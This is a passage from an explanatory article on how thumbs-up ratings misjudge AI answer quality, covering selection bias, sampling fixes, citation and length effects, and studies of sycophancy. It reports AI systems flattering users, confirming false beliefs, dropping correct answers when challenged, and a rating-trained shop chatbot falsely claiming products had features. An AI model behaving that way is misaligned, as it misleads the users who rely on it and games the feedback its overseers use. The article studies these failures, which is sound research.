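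If the original assumption holds within both topics, so that users rate 1% of good answers and 6% of bad ones in each, the thumbs-up share is 60% for cooking and 14% for tax. Post-stratification then gives 49%, which is better than the unadjusted 40% but still 31 points too low. Finer topics don't necessarily help, because even among people who all ask how to reset a password, those who get a useless answer may be more likely to rate it.

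### A test with simulated ratings

In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026), Morandi and Viswanathan of Cisco tried to get around the missing ratio with a statistical model. They needed answers whose quality they knew, so they used UltraFeedback, a public data set in which GPT-4 scored answers from other language models. They took 20,000 answers and counted the 62.5% that scored at least 7 out of 10 as good. They then used software to group the questions into 18 topics by meaning, and dropped about half of the answers because they didn't fit any topic well.

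Next they simulated users who always rated honestly. These users rated between 2% and 12% of good answers, depending on the topic. In the main test, bad answers drew up to ten times as many ratings as good ones, and this ratio also varied by topic.

The thumbs-up share (the "naive mean") was 26%, which was 36 points too low. Weighting by topic raised it to 38%. The researchers also tried five Bayesian models, which start from a range of plausible values for each unknown (a prior) and update it with the data. Four of these had only weak priors about users' rating habits, and their estimates were off by 22 to 33 points. One of the four gave an estimate that was too high, 85%, because it assumed the same rating rates in every topic.

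The fifth, "informed" model started from the belief that users rate around 7% of good answers and rate bad answers around 2.5 times as often, with a fair amount of room on either side. It had no special information about quality. Its estimate was 55%, about 8 points too low. The researchers repeated the test with other limits on the ratio, and these were the errors in percentage points:

| Highest ratio of rating rates, bad to good | Thumbs-up share | Weighting by topic | Informed model |
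|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 31.2 | 12.9 |

Morandi and Viswanathan give the errors in the first column as 25 to 43 points, but the 25 looks like a typo for 2.5. The informed model's errors run from 4 to 13 points, as they report. In the top row, where users rate good and bad answers equally often, the informed model has a larger error than the uncorrected share because it corrects for a bias that isn't there.

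The test also favored the informed model, because its starting guess of 7% is exactly the midpoint of the 2% to 12% range that the researchers used to simulate the ratings. In 50 repetitions of the main test, the model's 95% interval contained the true quality every time, but the typical interval was 40 points wide. That width accurately reflects how little the ratings reveal, but the interval is far too wide to tell whether a new version is three points better than the old one.

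A company would have to find its own priors. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest taking the thumbs-up and thumbs-down counts from a dashboard and assuming, for this step only, that half of the answers are good. In the 100,000-answer example, there are 1.5 thumbs-down for each thumbs-up, so the company would start with a ratio of 1.5. Multiplying the odds of 2/3 by 1.5 gives even odds, or 50%. Any other pair of counts would also give 50%, because the method starts by assuming 50%.

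The researchers argue that this isn't circular because their priors are wide enough to allow for other levels of quality. They also cite industry surveys that put negative feedback at 1.5 to 6 times positive feedback. But if b/g can be anywhere in that range, the example's counts fit any quality from 50% to 80%. Wide priors keep the model's estimate from being too certain, but the company still can't determine where between 50% and 80% its quality lies.

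*Bias-Corrected Multi-Agent User Feedback Analysis System for LLM Performance Optimization*, a filing by Gupta and Morandi (2025), mentions a real deployment where the ratings suggested 34% quality and the "recovered" figure was 83%. By the odds formula, dissatisfied users would have to rate about nine and a half times as often as satisfied ones to produce this gap, which is possible. However, the filing's abstract gives no data and no method of measurement, and the word "recovered" suggests that the 83% came from a correction rather than from people grading the answers. One thinly documented case is not enough to treat a gap of 49 points as typical.

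### Asking a random sample of users

A company can randomly choose which users to ask for a rating instead of modeling who presses the thumbs. For example, it might pick one answer in a thousand and show the user who received it a short question about it. If everyone asked replied, the result would be an unbiased estimate of the share of answers that users approve of.

Not everyone will reply, so some selection bias remains. Suppose the company asks about 10,000 random answers, of which 80% are good, and gets replies from 30% of the satisfied users and 45% of the dissatisfied ones. It receives 2,400 positive replies and 900 negative ones, so 73% are positive. The error is 7 points instead of 40 because asking users brings the two groups' response rates much closer together. The range of possible values is also narrower. Even if the company assumes nothing about the people who didn't reply,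 between 24% and 91% of the 10,000 answers must be good.

Karaman's hotel data give some idea of how well this works with real people. The hotel group asked a random quarter of 389,789 survey takers to post a review. Being asked made everyone more likely to post, but it had the largest effect on guests with middling experiences, so the reviews came closer to the guests' private scores. The extremes were still over-represented. Guests who gave 10 out of 10 were 35% of those asked and 43% of those who then posted a review. Requested and spontaneous reviews overstated the average guest's satisfaction by about the same amount. The private scores are also self-selected, since only about 2% of guests who were emailed the survey filled it in.

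*The Weekend Effect in Online Reviews* (2025) found that review requests sent at the weekend bring in more negative reviews than those sent on weekdays, mainly because different people respond. A company that surveyed users of its old version on a Wednesday and users of the new one on a Saturday might wrongly conclude that the new version was worse.

Anthropic runs a survey of this kind in Claude Code, its programming assistant. The program sometimes asks "How is Claude doing this session?" and records either a score from 1 to 3 or a dismissal. Counting dismissals lets Anthropic calculate a response rate, which it can't do from an unused thumbs button. But users can turn the survey off or change the probability that it appears, so the sample isn't fully random. Anthropic also doesn't train on the scores or keep transcripts with them, which protects users' privacy but leaves it without the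 conversation that led to a low score.

### Grading a random sample of answers

A company can avoid depending on users' replies by drawing a random sample from all the answers in its logs, rated or not, and having annotators grade them. If the annotators are right, the share of good answers in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the share in the whole system. For a sample of n answers, the 95% margin of error is roughly

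1.96 × √(q × (1 − q) / n)

With q = 0.8 and n = 400, this is 0.039, or about plus or minus 4 points. The margin hardly depends on how many answers the system gives, so a sample of 400 is about as informative for a billion answers as for 100,000. At ten minutes each, grading 400 answers takes about 67 hours. Halving the margin to 2 points takes four times as many answers. Grading is slower and more expensive than counting thumbs, but an estimate from 400 graded answers will usually be within 4 points of the true value, while the estimate from 2,000 thumbs ratings in the example was off by 40.

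A plain random sample contains few answers on rare topics. If 2% of questions are about medicine, a sample of 400 will include about eight medical answers. The company can instead draw 200 medical answers and 400 others at random, then weight the two results by 2% and 98%. This is post-stratification again, but now its assumption holds because the company picks answers at random within each topic, so their quality doesn't affect which ones are graded.

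Annotators make mistakes, and a larger sample doesn't remove the resulting bias. If they wrongly reject 10% of good answers and wrongly accept 10% of bad ones, a system that gives good answers 80% of the time will score 74%. They may also misjudge what the user wanted. The company can measure some of this error by having a second annotator or an expert grade some of the same answers.

Morandi and Viswanathan recommend grading a sample of answers as a check on their corrected estimates, and a company could also use the sample to estimate the missing ratio, b/g, directly. If 80% of the sampled answers are good in a week with 800 thumbs-up and 1,200 thumbs-down, b/g is about 6, or between 5 and 8 allowing for the sample's margin of error. The company could use that ratio to interpret daily ratings until it grades the next sample, but only while users' rating habits stay the same. In the month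 when users rated only 3% of bad answers, a ratio of 6 would give an estimate of 89% good answers, while a new graded sample would still show about 80%.

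## What ratings respond to besides correctness

If every user rated every answer, there would be no sampling problem, but the thumbs-up share would still measure how often users approve of answers rather than how often the answers are correct. People usually rate an answer right away, without checking it, and they react to its look and tone as well as its content.

Let q be the share of answers that are correct, a the share of correct answers that users approve of, and w the share of wrong answers that they approve of. If everyone rates,

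thumbs-up share = q × a + (1 − q) × w

Suppose 80% of a model's answers are correct, and users approve of 90% of those. Users also approve of 70% of the wrong answers, because many errors are hard to spot. The thumbs-up share is then 86%. If a new version gets only 75% of answers right and approval rates stay the same, the share drops by just one point, to 85%. If the new version also looks more authoritative, and users approve of 80% of its wrong answers, its share is 87.5%, higher than that of the more accurate version.

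These numbers are invented, but researchers have found several things that could have this effect.

### Citations and length

Citations ought to help, since they let users check an answer. To find out how people respond to them, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected about 12,000 votes on a public website. Visitors typed their own questions, saw answers from two anonymous AI search systems, and chose the better one. The researchers then added a term to the Bradley–Terry formula for a visible difference between the answers:

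P(user prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + β × d))

Here s_A and s_B are the overall strengths of the two systems, d is the normalised difference in a feature such as the number of citations, and β measures how much that difference matters. β was 0.209 for citations and 0.334 for length. If two systems were equally strong, one with a one-unit lead in citations would get 55% of the votes, and one with a one-unit lead in length would get 58%. The preference for length was less than half as strong for simple factual lookups, but these made up only about a fifth of the questions.

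The liking for citations can do harm because it extends to citations that don't support the text. For about 800 conversations, the researchers had a language model split each answer into claims and compare every claim with the page it cited. Citations that supported the claim had a coefficient of 0.29, and irrelevant ones had a coefficient of 0.27. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. If this carries over to the lawn question, an answer that says "this product is safe for grass" would gain almost as much from a link to a general gardening page as from a link to the product's label.

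This is a correlation, and it could have other explanations. A thorough answer makes more claims, so it may contain more citations of both kinds, and people may have voted for the thoroughness. The language model will also have mislabelled some citations, which would make the two coefficients look more alike than they are. Also, people giving a thumbs rating see only one answer, so they can't compare its number of links with another's. I would still be surprised if the effect disappeared for thumbs, because few people open the links under an answer they already find convincing.

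People who know the subject and can look at the sources behave differently. *SciArena* (2025) describes a similar voting site for questions about scientific literature. Its voters clearly preferred relevant, correctly attributed citations, and their coefficient for length was only 0.141. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 12,249 comparisons made by 102 researchers on that site. After controlling for length and content, one standard deviation more citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points. Citing a more varied set of sources raised it by 1.8 points.

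So not all raters like citations. But people who rate AI overviews are probably more like Search Arena visitors than like researchers judging papers in their own field. They may be less careful than either group, since both came to compare answers.

Replacing users with an LLM judge (a language model prompted to grade answers) does not by itself solve the problem. Hou and colleagues had four such judges make the same comparisons without access to the sources. All four responded more strongly to varied citations than the researchers did, by 5.2 to 7.5 points, and two strongly preferred longer answers.

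### Refusals, bad news and facts

A correct answer can also be unwelcome. Someone who asks how to appeal a parking fine may learn that the deadline passed last week. If they press thumbs-down, a reward model will learn that the answer was bad, although no honest answer would have pleased them. (Whether users also reward a system for agreeing with them is a separate question, which the next section takes up.)

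The evidence is clearest for refusals. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on the hearts that users gave Meta's chatbot, and the model sometimes penalised valid refusals because users rarely react warmly to them. Removing the examples that caused this with a safety classifier barely helped, so the researchers left them in and relied on a separate safety reward model to counteract the penalty.

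The hearts were also a poor guide to whether answers were factual. The answers that the reward model scored highest were often farewells or emotional or empathetic messages, and the model appeared to be bad at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones. Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably only useful for improving tone or style. Yet it did well at the task they had trained it for, scoring an answer that had received a heart above one that hadn't about 85% of the time. A company that checks only how well its reward model predicts ratings could therefore get an excellent result from a model that is bad at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

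Some of this may be specific to Meta's set-up. A heart is a warmer gesture than a thumbs-up, so it probably depends more on tone. The reward model was also fairly small and couldn't look anything up, so it might have struggled with facts whatever data it was trained on. And the paper gives no figures for the factual comparison. Still, better reward models wouldn't fully solve the problem. Han and colleagues did find that users gave hearts to factual answers, but they describe these as answers that users *perceived* as correct. That would include the answer about the weedkiller, if the user believed it was safe and hadn't yet seen it kill the grass.

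### Four biases in Meta's user signals

Another team at Meta trained models to predict thumbs-up and other reactions to AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports four biases in these models. The findings are about social chat, and the AI search examples that follow are my own illustrations.

Users often delayed their feedback, giving no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question and then reacting to the concrete answer at the end. The models learned to favour wordy answers over clarifying questions. Suppose someone asks an AI search system when to prune a hydrangea. The system asks which kind, the user replies, and the advice that follows gets a thumbs-up. The clarifying question made the advice correct but got no thumbs-up. A model trained on many such conversations might skip the question and write a long answer covering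 every kind of hydrangea.

Users typically gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was often thanking them or wishing them good night. In the hearts data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. In AI search, someone might plan a trip to Lisbon over five questions and then type "great, that's everything". The system's reply, "Have a wonderful trip!", could get the thumbs-up, while the answer with the train times gets nothing.

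*Topic mix.* The ratio of positive to negative ratings differed greatly between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so, as with the hearts, a model could predict the rating from the topic alone. Suppose half of an AI search system's ratings are for recipes, with 90% thumbs-up, and half are for answers about parking fines, with 40% thumbs-up. A model that predicts thumbs-up for every recipe and thumbs-down for every answer about fines will be right 75% of the time without reading the answers. It will also score a recipe that leaves out the flour as highly as a good one.

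The models gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed in previous turns and too little to the quality of the latest answer. For example, someone might ask three times why the light on their router is blinking, getting angrier with each useless answer. If the fourth answer solves the problem, a model with this bias would still give it a low score because of the earlier angry messages.

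Having users rate every turn would reduce the effects of delayed feedback and endings, because the clarifying question and the train times would each get their own rating. It would do much less to reduce the effects of topic and mood, because people might still rate answers about recipes higher than answers about parking fines, and still take out their frustration on whichever answer came next.

Nie and colleagues don't say how large any of the four biases is, and they describe their study as small. Some of the biases matter less for AI overviews than for chat. A single overview above a list of links has no earlier turns and no goodbye, so topic is probably the main concern there. All four could appear in a search product that takes follow-up questions. Meta kept its thumbs model out of direct reinforcement learning because of these biases, a decision that also followed the failure of one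 released version.

### A better tool with worse ratings

The Meta reports show what goes wrong in models trained on reactions, and a Microsoft Research experiment shows the same kind of gap in the ratings themselves. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) asked 297 workers in the United States to write two business documents with an AI assistant: a proposal on a four-day week for city employees and a plan for introducing hybrid work at a client company.

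The researchers randomly assigned 144 people to use an ordinary chat window beside a document. The other 153 used the same language model, but for the first document the tool made them plan before it wrote a draft. It asked who the reader was, what the document should achieve, and how deep it should go, then offered choices about the analysis and structure. Everyone used the ordinary version for the second document.

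An LLM judge graded the documents on seven criteria, such as the quality of the argument and the feasibility of the plan. These were the main results for the first document:

| | Ordinary tool | Planning tool |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness of the AI (1 to 5) | 4.77 | 4.40 |
| Feeling of control (1 to 5) | 4.09 | 3.78 |
| Mental load (1 to 10) | 3.96 | 4.71 |
| Time taken | 16 minutes | 28 minutes |
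| Quality compared with the ordinary tool | – | 0.29 standard deviations higher |

A difference of 0.29 standard deviations is fairly small. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random document from the planning group would score higher than a random one from the other group about 58% of the time. The planning group also wrote better second documents, by 0.21 standard deviations, even though they no longer had the planning questions. But they rated the AI 0.34 points less helpful, after adjustment for differences between the groups (95% interval 0.17 to 0.51). A company that chose between the two tools by helpfulness ratings would have picked the one that produced worse documents.

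The workers may not have been wrong. The planning tool took 11 more minutes and was more stressful to use, and someone who just needs an acceptable document by noon may reasonably prefer the quick one. In that case the rating is a fair measure of what the tool was like to use, but it shouldn't be read as a measure of quality. The workers also had little chance to judge quality, because each had used only one of the tools when they gave the rating and hadn't seen anyone else's document.

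The experiment's main quality score comes from a language model whose agreement with human graders was only moderate (a correlation of 0.66). The human graders, who scored 107 of the documents, found a larger advantage for the planning tool than the model did on the same documents, but they saw the original formatting, which may have influenced them, while the model saw plain text. The researchers didn't preregister the study, so they hadn't publicly committed to an analysis in advance. Its main limits as evidence about AI search are that it changed the interface rather than the answers, and that people filled in a five-point survey rather than giving a thumbs up or down. The experiment is good evidence that helpfulness ratings and quality can move in opposite directions, but it can't show how often they do so in search.

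### Asking again later

If people rate answers too early, a company could wait to ask for ratings until they know how things turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) explain in *RLHS* that this might help because a person who rates an answer immediately has to predict its consequences, and the answer itself influences that prediction. A chatbot can therefore earn a better rating by making the user too optimistic, which no longer works once the user has seen the outcome.

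They tested this in a simulated shop. A chatbot could see the features of three products, and a language model playing the customer had to ask about them before buying one or leaving. The researchers scored the result as follows:

- If the customer bought nothing, the score was 0.
- If the product didn't meet the customer's requirement, the score was −1.
- If it did, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid. Someone who paid $1,000 for a television when a suitable one cost $800 would score 0.8.

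When the researchers trained the chatbot on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while the true score fell below zero, meaning the average customer would have done better to leave the shop. In one example, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, and the chatbot claimed that two of the three had it, though none did. When the simulated customers learned something about the outcome before rating, the chatbot trained on their ratings said that no television qualified. Its true score rose during training and ended above zero.

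This is also the best evidence here on unwelcome answers, since "none of these has what you want" is the sort of answer that gets a poor immediate rating. But the ratings in these training runs came from language models, which may be easier or harder to fool than people. The researchers also ran a study with human participants, who had better outcomes and were more satisfied with the chatbot trained on later ratings.

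Collecting later ratings would be difficult for a real search company. If it waited two weeks to ask the gardener whether the weedkiller worked, it would have to store the question, the answer and a way to reach the gardener until then, which people may not want for a question about their health. The rating would also arrive too late for a one-week A/B test or for a fault that needs fixing today. And the outcome may have another cause, such as a drought that killed the grass.

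Many people also won't reply to a later request for a rating. In the Microsoft experiment, only about half of the workers completed a survey three days later, although completing it gave them a chance to win about £30. Ordinary users have less reason to reply unless the answer turned out badly for them, so the ratings still have selection bias, even though each one is much better informed.

Liang and colleagues avoid the wait by simulating the outcome, a method they call "hindsight simulation". They argue that the simulator doesn't have to be perfect, because its errors don't depend on what the chatbot told the user, so distorting the facts wouldn't improve the chatbot's ratings. This argument seems right for deception but helps less with honest mistakes. In the simulated shop, a table listed the true features of every product. AI search has no such table, and if the simulator has the same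 wrong information about the weedkiller as the search system, the simulated lawn will survive. If the simulator has the right information, the company could use it to check the answer directly.

Later ratings are probably most useful for a small random sample of questions with a clear outcome that the user will notice, such as whether a repair worked or a shop was open. They won't help with a question about the causes of the First World War, since nothing in the next two weeks will show the user that the answer was wrong.

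### What users can see for themselves

Immediate ratings still have some value. Under the formula at the start of this section, they are informative to the extent that users approve of correct answers more often than wrong ones, and for some faults that difference is probably large.

Users can easily tell when an answer misses their intent. Someone who asks about "jaguar maintenance", meaning the car, will immediately see that advice on feeding big cats is not what they wanted. When Miroyan and colleagues had three experts judge a sample of 100 votes, the experts agreed with the users 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Some of the disagreement will be due to users knowing better than the experts what they wanted.

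Users can often spot stale facts too, at least on subjects they follow. In one Search Arena comparison about sports news, the user rejected an answer that cited Wikipedia and chose one that cited a news outlet's more current sports pages. Answers that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse in general, and the researchers suggest this is partly because Wikipedia doesn't suit questions about current events.

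Better evidence comes from an experiment that compared the same Google model with and without web search. The researchers ran it on a general chat site, where users didn't expect a search, and hid the citations so that they couldn't sway the vote. Neither version clearly won overall across 544 comparisons, but users significantly preferred the one with search for factual lookups. They must have been responding to the text itself, and the researchers attributed the preference to precise figures, dates and names. I think this counts in favour of user ratings, though a precise date can impress people even when it is wrong.

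Users need no expertise to notice broken formatting or an answer in the wrong language. Nie and colleagues found that their chatbot often left formatting marks unclosed and answered Hindi messages in English. They don't say that thumbs ratings revealed these faults, but any user could have reported them. In a smaller set of 169 comparisons, Hou and colleagues found that expert annotators marked answers down when the numbered citations didn't match the list of references. Readers can notice this kind of mismatch too, without opening the sources.

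An AI search company could expect a burst of thumbs-down ratings within hours if an update made its answers appear in the wrong language. If the same update made the system confuse weedkillers for lawns with weedkillers for gravel paths, the ratings might hardly change, and the company would need annotators with time to look up the products to catch the error.

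## Whether ratings reward agreement

Users may miss an error because it is hard to check, like the weedkiller mix-up, or because they already believe it. Suppose someone has read that vaccines cause autism and asks an AI search system to explain how. Vaccines don't cause autism, so a good answer has to contradict the person who is about to rate it.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, use the word sycophancy for a model's seeking human approval in unwanted ways. In practice this mostly means agreeing with or flattering users who need correction or doubt. The hypothesis about ratings is that users rate an answer higher because it agrees with them, including when they are wrong:

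P(thumbs-up | user wrong, answer agrees) > P(thumbs-up | user wrong, answer corrects)

The two answers have to be alike in other ways, such as clarity and politeness.

Well-rated answers would tend to agree with the user even if users cared only about accuracy, so this tendency doesn't show that ratings reward agreement. Suppose 1,000 people state a belief in their question and 800 of them are right. The system answers correctly 90% of the time, whether or not the user is right, and when both are wrong, they make the same mistake. Users give every correct answer a thumbs-up and every wrong one a thumbs-down. The system agrees with 740 of them, and 720 of those answers are correct, so 97% get a thumbs-up. It disagrees with 260, and 180 of those answers are correct, so 69% get a thumbs-up. The gap arises only because the answers that agree are more often correct. To test whether users reward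 agreement itself, researchers have to look at cases where the user is wrong.

Researchers have to test people's ratings as well as the models' behaviour. Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five AI assistants in four ways. They said they liked or disliked a text before asking for feedback on it, asked "Are you sure?" after a correct answer, suggested a wrong answer along with the question, and credited famous poems to the wrong poet. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of the questions when challenged. Models have changed a lot since 2023, but they still give way when challenged. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) repeatedly challenged GPT-5.4-mini on questions about common misconceptions. It was 60% accurate with no special instructions and 82% accurate when told to put accuracy before agreement.

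Such tests don't show that ratings caused the behaviour, because sycophancy can also come from what a model reads just before it answers. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) reports that wrongful agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models when a one-paragraph profile of the user was placed before each question.

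### What the 2023 study found in people's choices

To find out what people reward, Sharma, Tong and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic data set in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful of two answers. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then used a regression, like the one Miroyan and colleagues used for citations and length, to estimate how much each feature contributed to the crowdworkers' choices. The features predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs the researchers had held back, about as well as a large reward model trained on the same data.

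No single feature had a large effect. The strongest raised an answer's chance of winning against an otherwise equal one from 50% to about 56%. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Being truthful also made an answer more likely to win.

This only partly supports the hypothesis. The regression holds truthfulness constant, as far as GPT-4 can judge it, but it pools users who were right with users who were wrong. In a separate test, people chose between convincing answers that confirmed a mistaken belief and answers that corrected it. They tended to prefer the correction, but not reliably.

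### Advice about quarrels

The best experiments on single answers are about personal advice. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three of them, with 2,405 participants in the United States.

In two of the experiments, people read about one of four disputes and imagined that they were the person asking for advice. The disputes came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In each case, the forum had judged that person to be in the wrong, while GPT-4o had taken their side. Participants didn't know the forum's verdict. They read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum, then wrote to the other person in the dispute and answered questions on scales that mostly ran from 1 to 7. In the third experiment, people talked with a chatbot for eight turns about a conflict from their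 own lives.

These are the estimated effects of a sycophantic reply compared with a critical one, in points on the seven-point scales:

| | Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, stated source varied (801) | Own conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
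| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

People rated the reply that took their side 9% to 15% higher for quality and trusted its source more. The advice also seems to have affected the letters they wrote. After a critical reply, 75% of letters apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after a sycophantic one. Changing the tone from machine-like to friendly had no significant effect on these judgements. People rated replies higher when they believed a human had written them, but sycophancy influenced them just as much when they believed the reply came from an AI.

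The imagined disputes are better evidence for the hypothesis than the live chats, even though the chats were more realistic. Nobody established who was at fault in the participants' real conflicts. Some participants had presumably behaved well, and it is reasonable to give a low rating to a chatbot that wrongly condemns you. The critical chatbot was also quite extreme, as it was told to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", according to the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues. The experiments had no neutral version, partly because people often read neutral replies as approval. The difference in ratings therefore reflects both a liking for support and a dislike of being told off.

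One experiment suggests that people prefer a supportive AI even when a neutral one is available. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then picked the one they most wanted to continue with. The sycophantic AI got 54.6% of the choices, compared with the 33% expected by chance. The people who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

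Users could discount flattery if they noticed it, and they can notice it when asked. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) is a questionnaire on which people score a chatbot for uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. They scored chatbots built to be sycophantic 2.3 standard deviations higher overall than less sycophantic ones. Dan Jurafsky, senior author on the advice experiments, told Stanford (2026) that users know models flatter them. But in *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 people used two chatbots for a technical task without any hint that one was more sycophantic, and the vast majority couldn't tell the two apart. Someone giving a thumbs rating is in much the same position. Cheng and colleagues found that people described the sycophantic AI as objective or fair about as often as the critical one.

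### Thumbs on conversations with Claude

Researchers paid the participants in these experiments to answer survey questions, but Anthropic has studied thumbs ratings from real users. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) sampled more than 500,000 rated conversations with Claude from late 2024 to late 2025. It looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values.

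A small model first screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on three kinds of potential:

- **Reality distortion.** A moderate case is one where Claude validates a questionable belief. In a severe one it confirms a delusion, such as a government plot against the user.
- **Value judgement distortion.** The user hands moral judgements to Claude, for example by regularly asking it whether they are a good person.
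- **Action distortion.** The user leaves personal decisions or messages to Claude and follows its instructions.

More than 95% of the model's grades were within one level of a human's. For all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher thumbs-up share than rated conversations as a whole. The pattern was consistent across subject areas, so the mix of topics doesn't explain it.

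This is probably because users got what they wanted. In a separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary conversations, the researchers found that reality distortion usually began with a user looking for confirmation. Claude gave it, often emphatically, and the user then made further claims based on it. Claude rarely invented facts outright. In the other two kinds, users asked who was right in a quarrel or what to text an ex-partner. They received a confident verdict or a message ready to send, so they had little reason to be displeased at that point.

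The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. When users had made a value judgement or taken an action that they seemed to regret, the thumbs-up share was well below the baseline. Some of these users had sent a message that Claude drafted and then returned to say things like "it wasn't me". But when users had come to believe something false, the share was still above the baseline. Most of them went on believing it, so they didn't know they had anything to complain about.

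The low ratings for regretted actions are less reassuring than they look. Such cases can be recognised from a transcript mainly when the user returns and expresses regret, so the method mostly finds users who are already unhappy. Someone who sent a disastrous message and never mentioned it to Claude would still be counted as satisfied.

The Anthropic study is weak evidence about agreement. Only reality distortion is close to sycophancy, since other problems it covers, such as writing a user's breakup text, can be too much help without being agreement. Ordinary sycophancy, such as failing to correct a mistaken statistic, counts as mild, and the comparison left out mild cases. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and there was no record of how the same user would have rated Claude if it had disagreed. Severe reality distortion also occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 ordinary conversations.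 The study does show that thumbs ratings from real users fail to penalise some of the worst cases of a model confirming false beliefs.

### Separating warranted agreement from sycophancy

Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked whether the user was right, which is necessary for testing the hypothesis. They used a language model to find the claims in each user's messages and label each as valid, partly valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, based on religion or values, or unverifiable. The model then rated each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. They counted agreement with a claim that needed correcting as inappropriate.

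One of the researchers' examples is the question of whether vaccines cause autism. A sycophantic answer mentions "various theories" and calls the science complex and still debated. It never says that vaccines cause autism, but the researchers class it as implicit agreement because it treats a settled question as open. A good answer says that scientists strongly reject the link and that the original study was retracted for fraud.

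The researchers applied this method to 41,783 graded instances from three data sets of human choices. HH-RLHF is the set that Sharma, Tong and colleagues had used. Chatbot Arena is a public site where visitors ask their own questions and vote between two answers, usually from different models. Community Alignment has choices among four answers by annotators in five countries, which the researchers split into pairs. For each data set they calculated a gap:

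gap = P(preferred answer is more agreeable) − P(preferred answer is less agreeable)

The gap is zero if people ignore agreement. The results in percentage points were:

| Claims in the user's messages | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
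| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, the preference for agreement is much larger when users are right about a fact than when they are wrong about a moral question. Much of what looked like a preference for flattery in 2023 may therefore have been a preference for correct answers. Community Alignment shows almost no preference for agreement overall, and a slight preference for pushback on invalid moral claims. Chatbot Arena best fits the hypothesis that ratings reward agreement, because its voters favoured agreement even more strongly when the user's moral claim was invalid than when it was contested. However, some groups in the published breakdown contain little more than 100 pairs, and chance could move a gap in groups that small by about 13 points, so the exact size of the +23.4 gap is somewhat uncertain.

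The researchers conclude that human preferences provide only a weak general push towards sycophancy, but one of their measures understates it. When they counted only inappropriate agreement, the gaps were +2.3 points in HH-RLHF, +2.0 in Chatbot Arena and +0.1 in Community Alignment. But in at least 80% of pairs, both answers agreed inappropriately or neither did, so those pairs couldn't show whether raters preferred such agreement. In the remaining pairs, the answer that agreed inappropriately won 58% of the time in HH-RLHF, 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment. The effects in the first two datasets are about as strong as the largest single effect in the 2023 regression.

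People also disliked being wrongly contradicted. In Chatbot Arena, when only one of the two answers disputed a user's correct claim, voters chose the other answer 74% of the time. A model trained to disagree more often would lose votes for good reason if it couldn't distinguish correct claims from incorrect ones.

The labels come from a language model and are not always right. On about 400 test examples, the model matched people's judgements roughly 92% of the time. On the real data, labels from different models matched only 71% to 78% of the time on whether an answer was inappropriate. Still, by all three models' labels, preferred answers were more agreeable on average in every data set.

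### Who is asked, and how

The three data sets put people in different roles. A Chatbot Arena voter has asked the question, may hold the belief it expresses, and has no guidelines beyond picking the better answer. If the voter describes a fight with a sister and one chatbot says the sister was right, the voter is partly judging their own behaviour. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers judged answers as if they had written the requests. Community Alignment was meant to capture a wide range of values, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues think this may have led its annotators to consider more than what they themselves liked.

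These explanations are plausible, but the comparison can't prove them, because the data sets also contain different questions and answers. Chatbot Arena usually compares two different models, and if the more agreeable one also writes better, it will win votes for both reasons. In Community Alignment, the answers in 70% of pairs were equally agreeable, so annotators had fewer chances to show a preference. Nationality may matter too. Among Community Alignment's American annotators, the gap for invalid factual claims was +10.1 points, although this rests on only about 125 choices.

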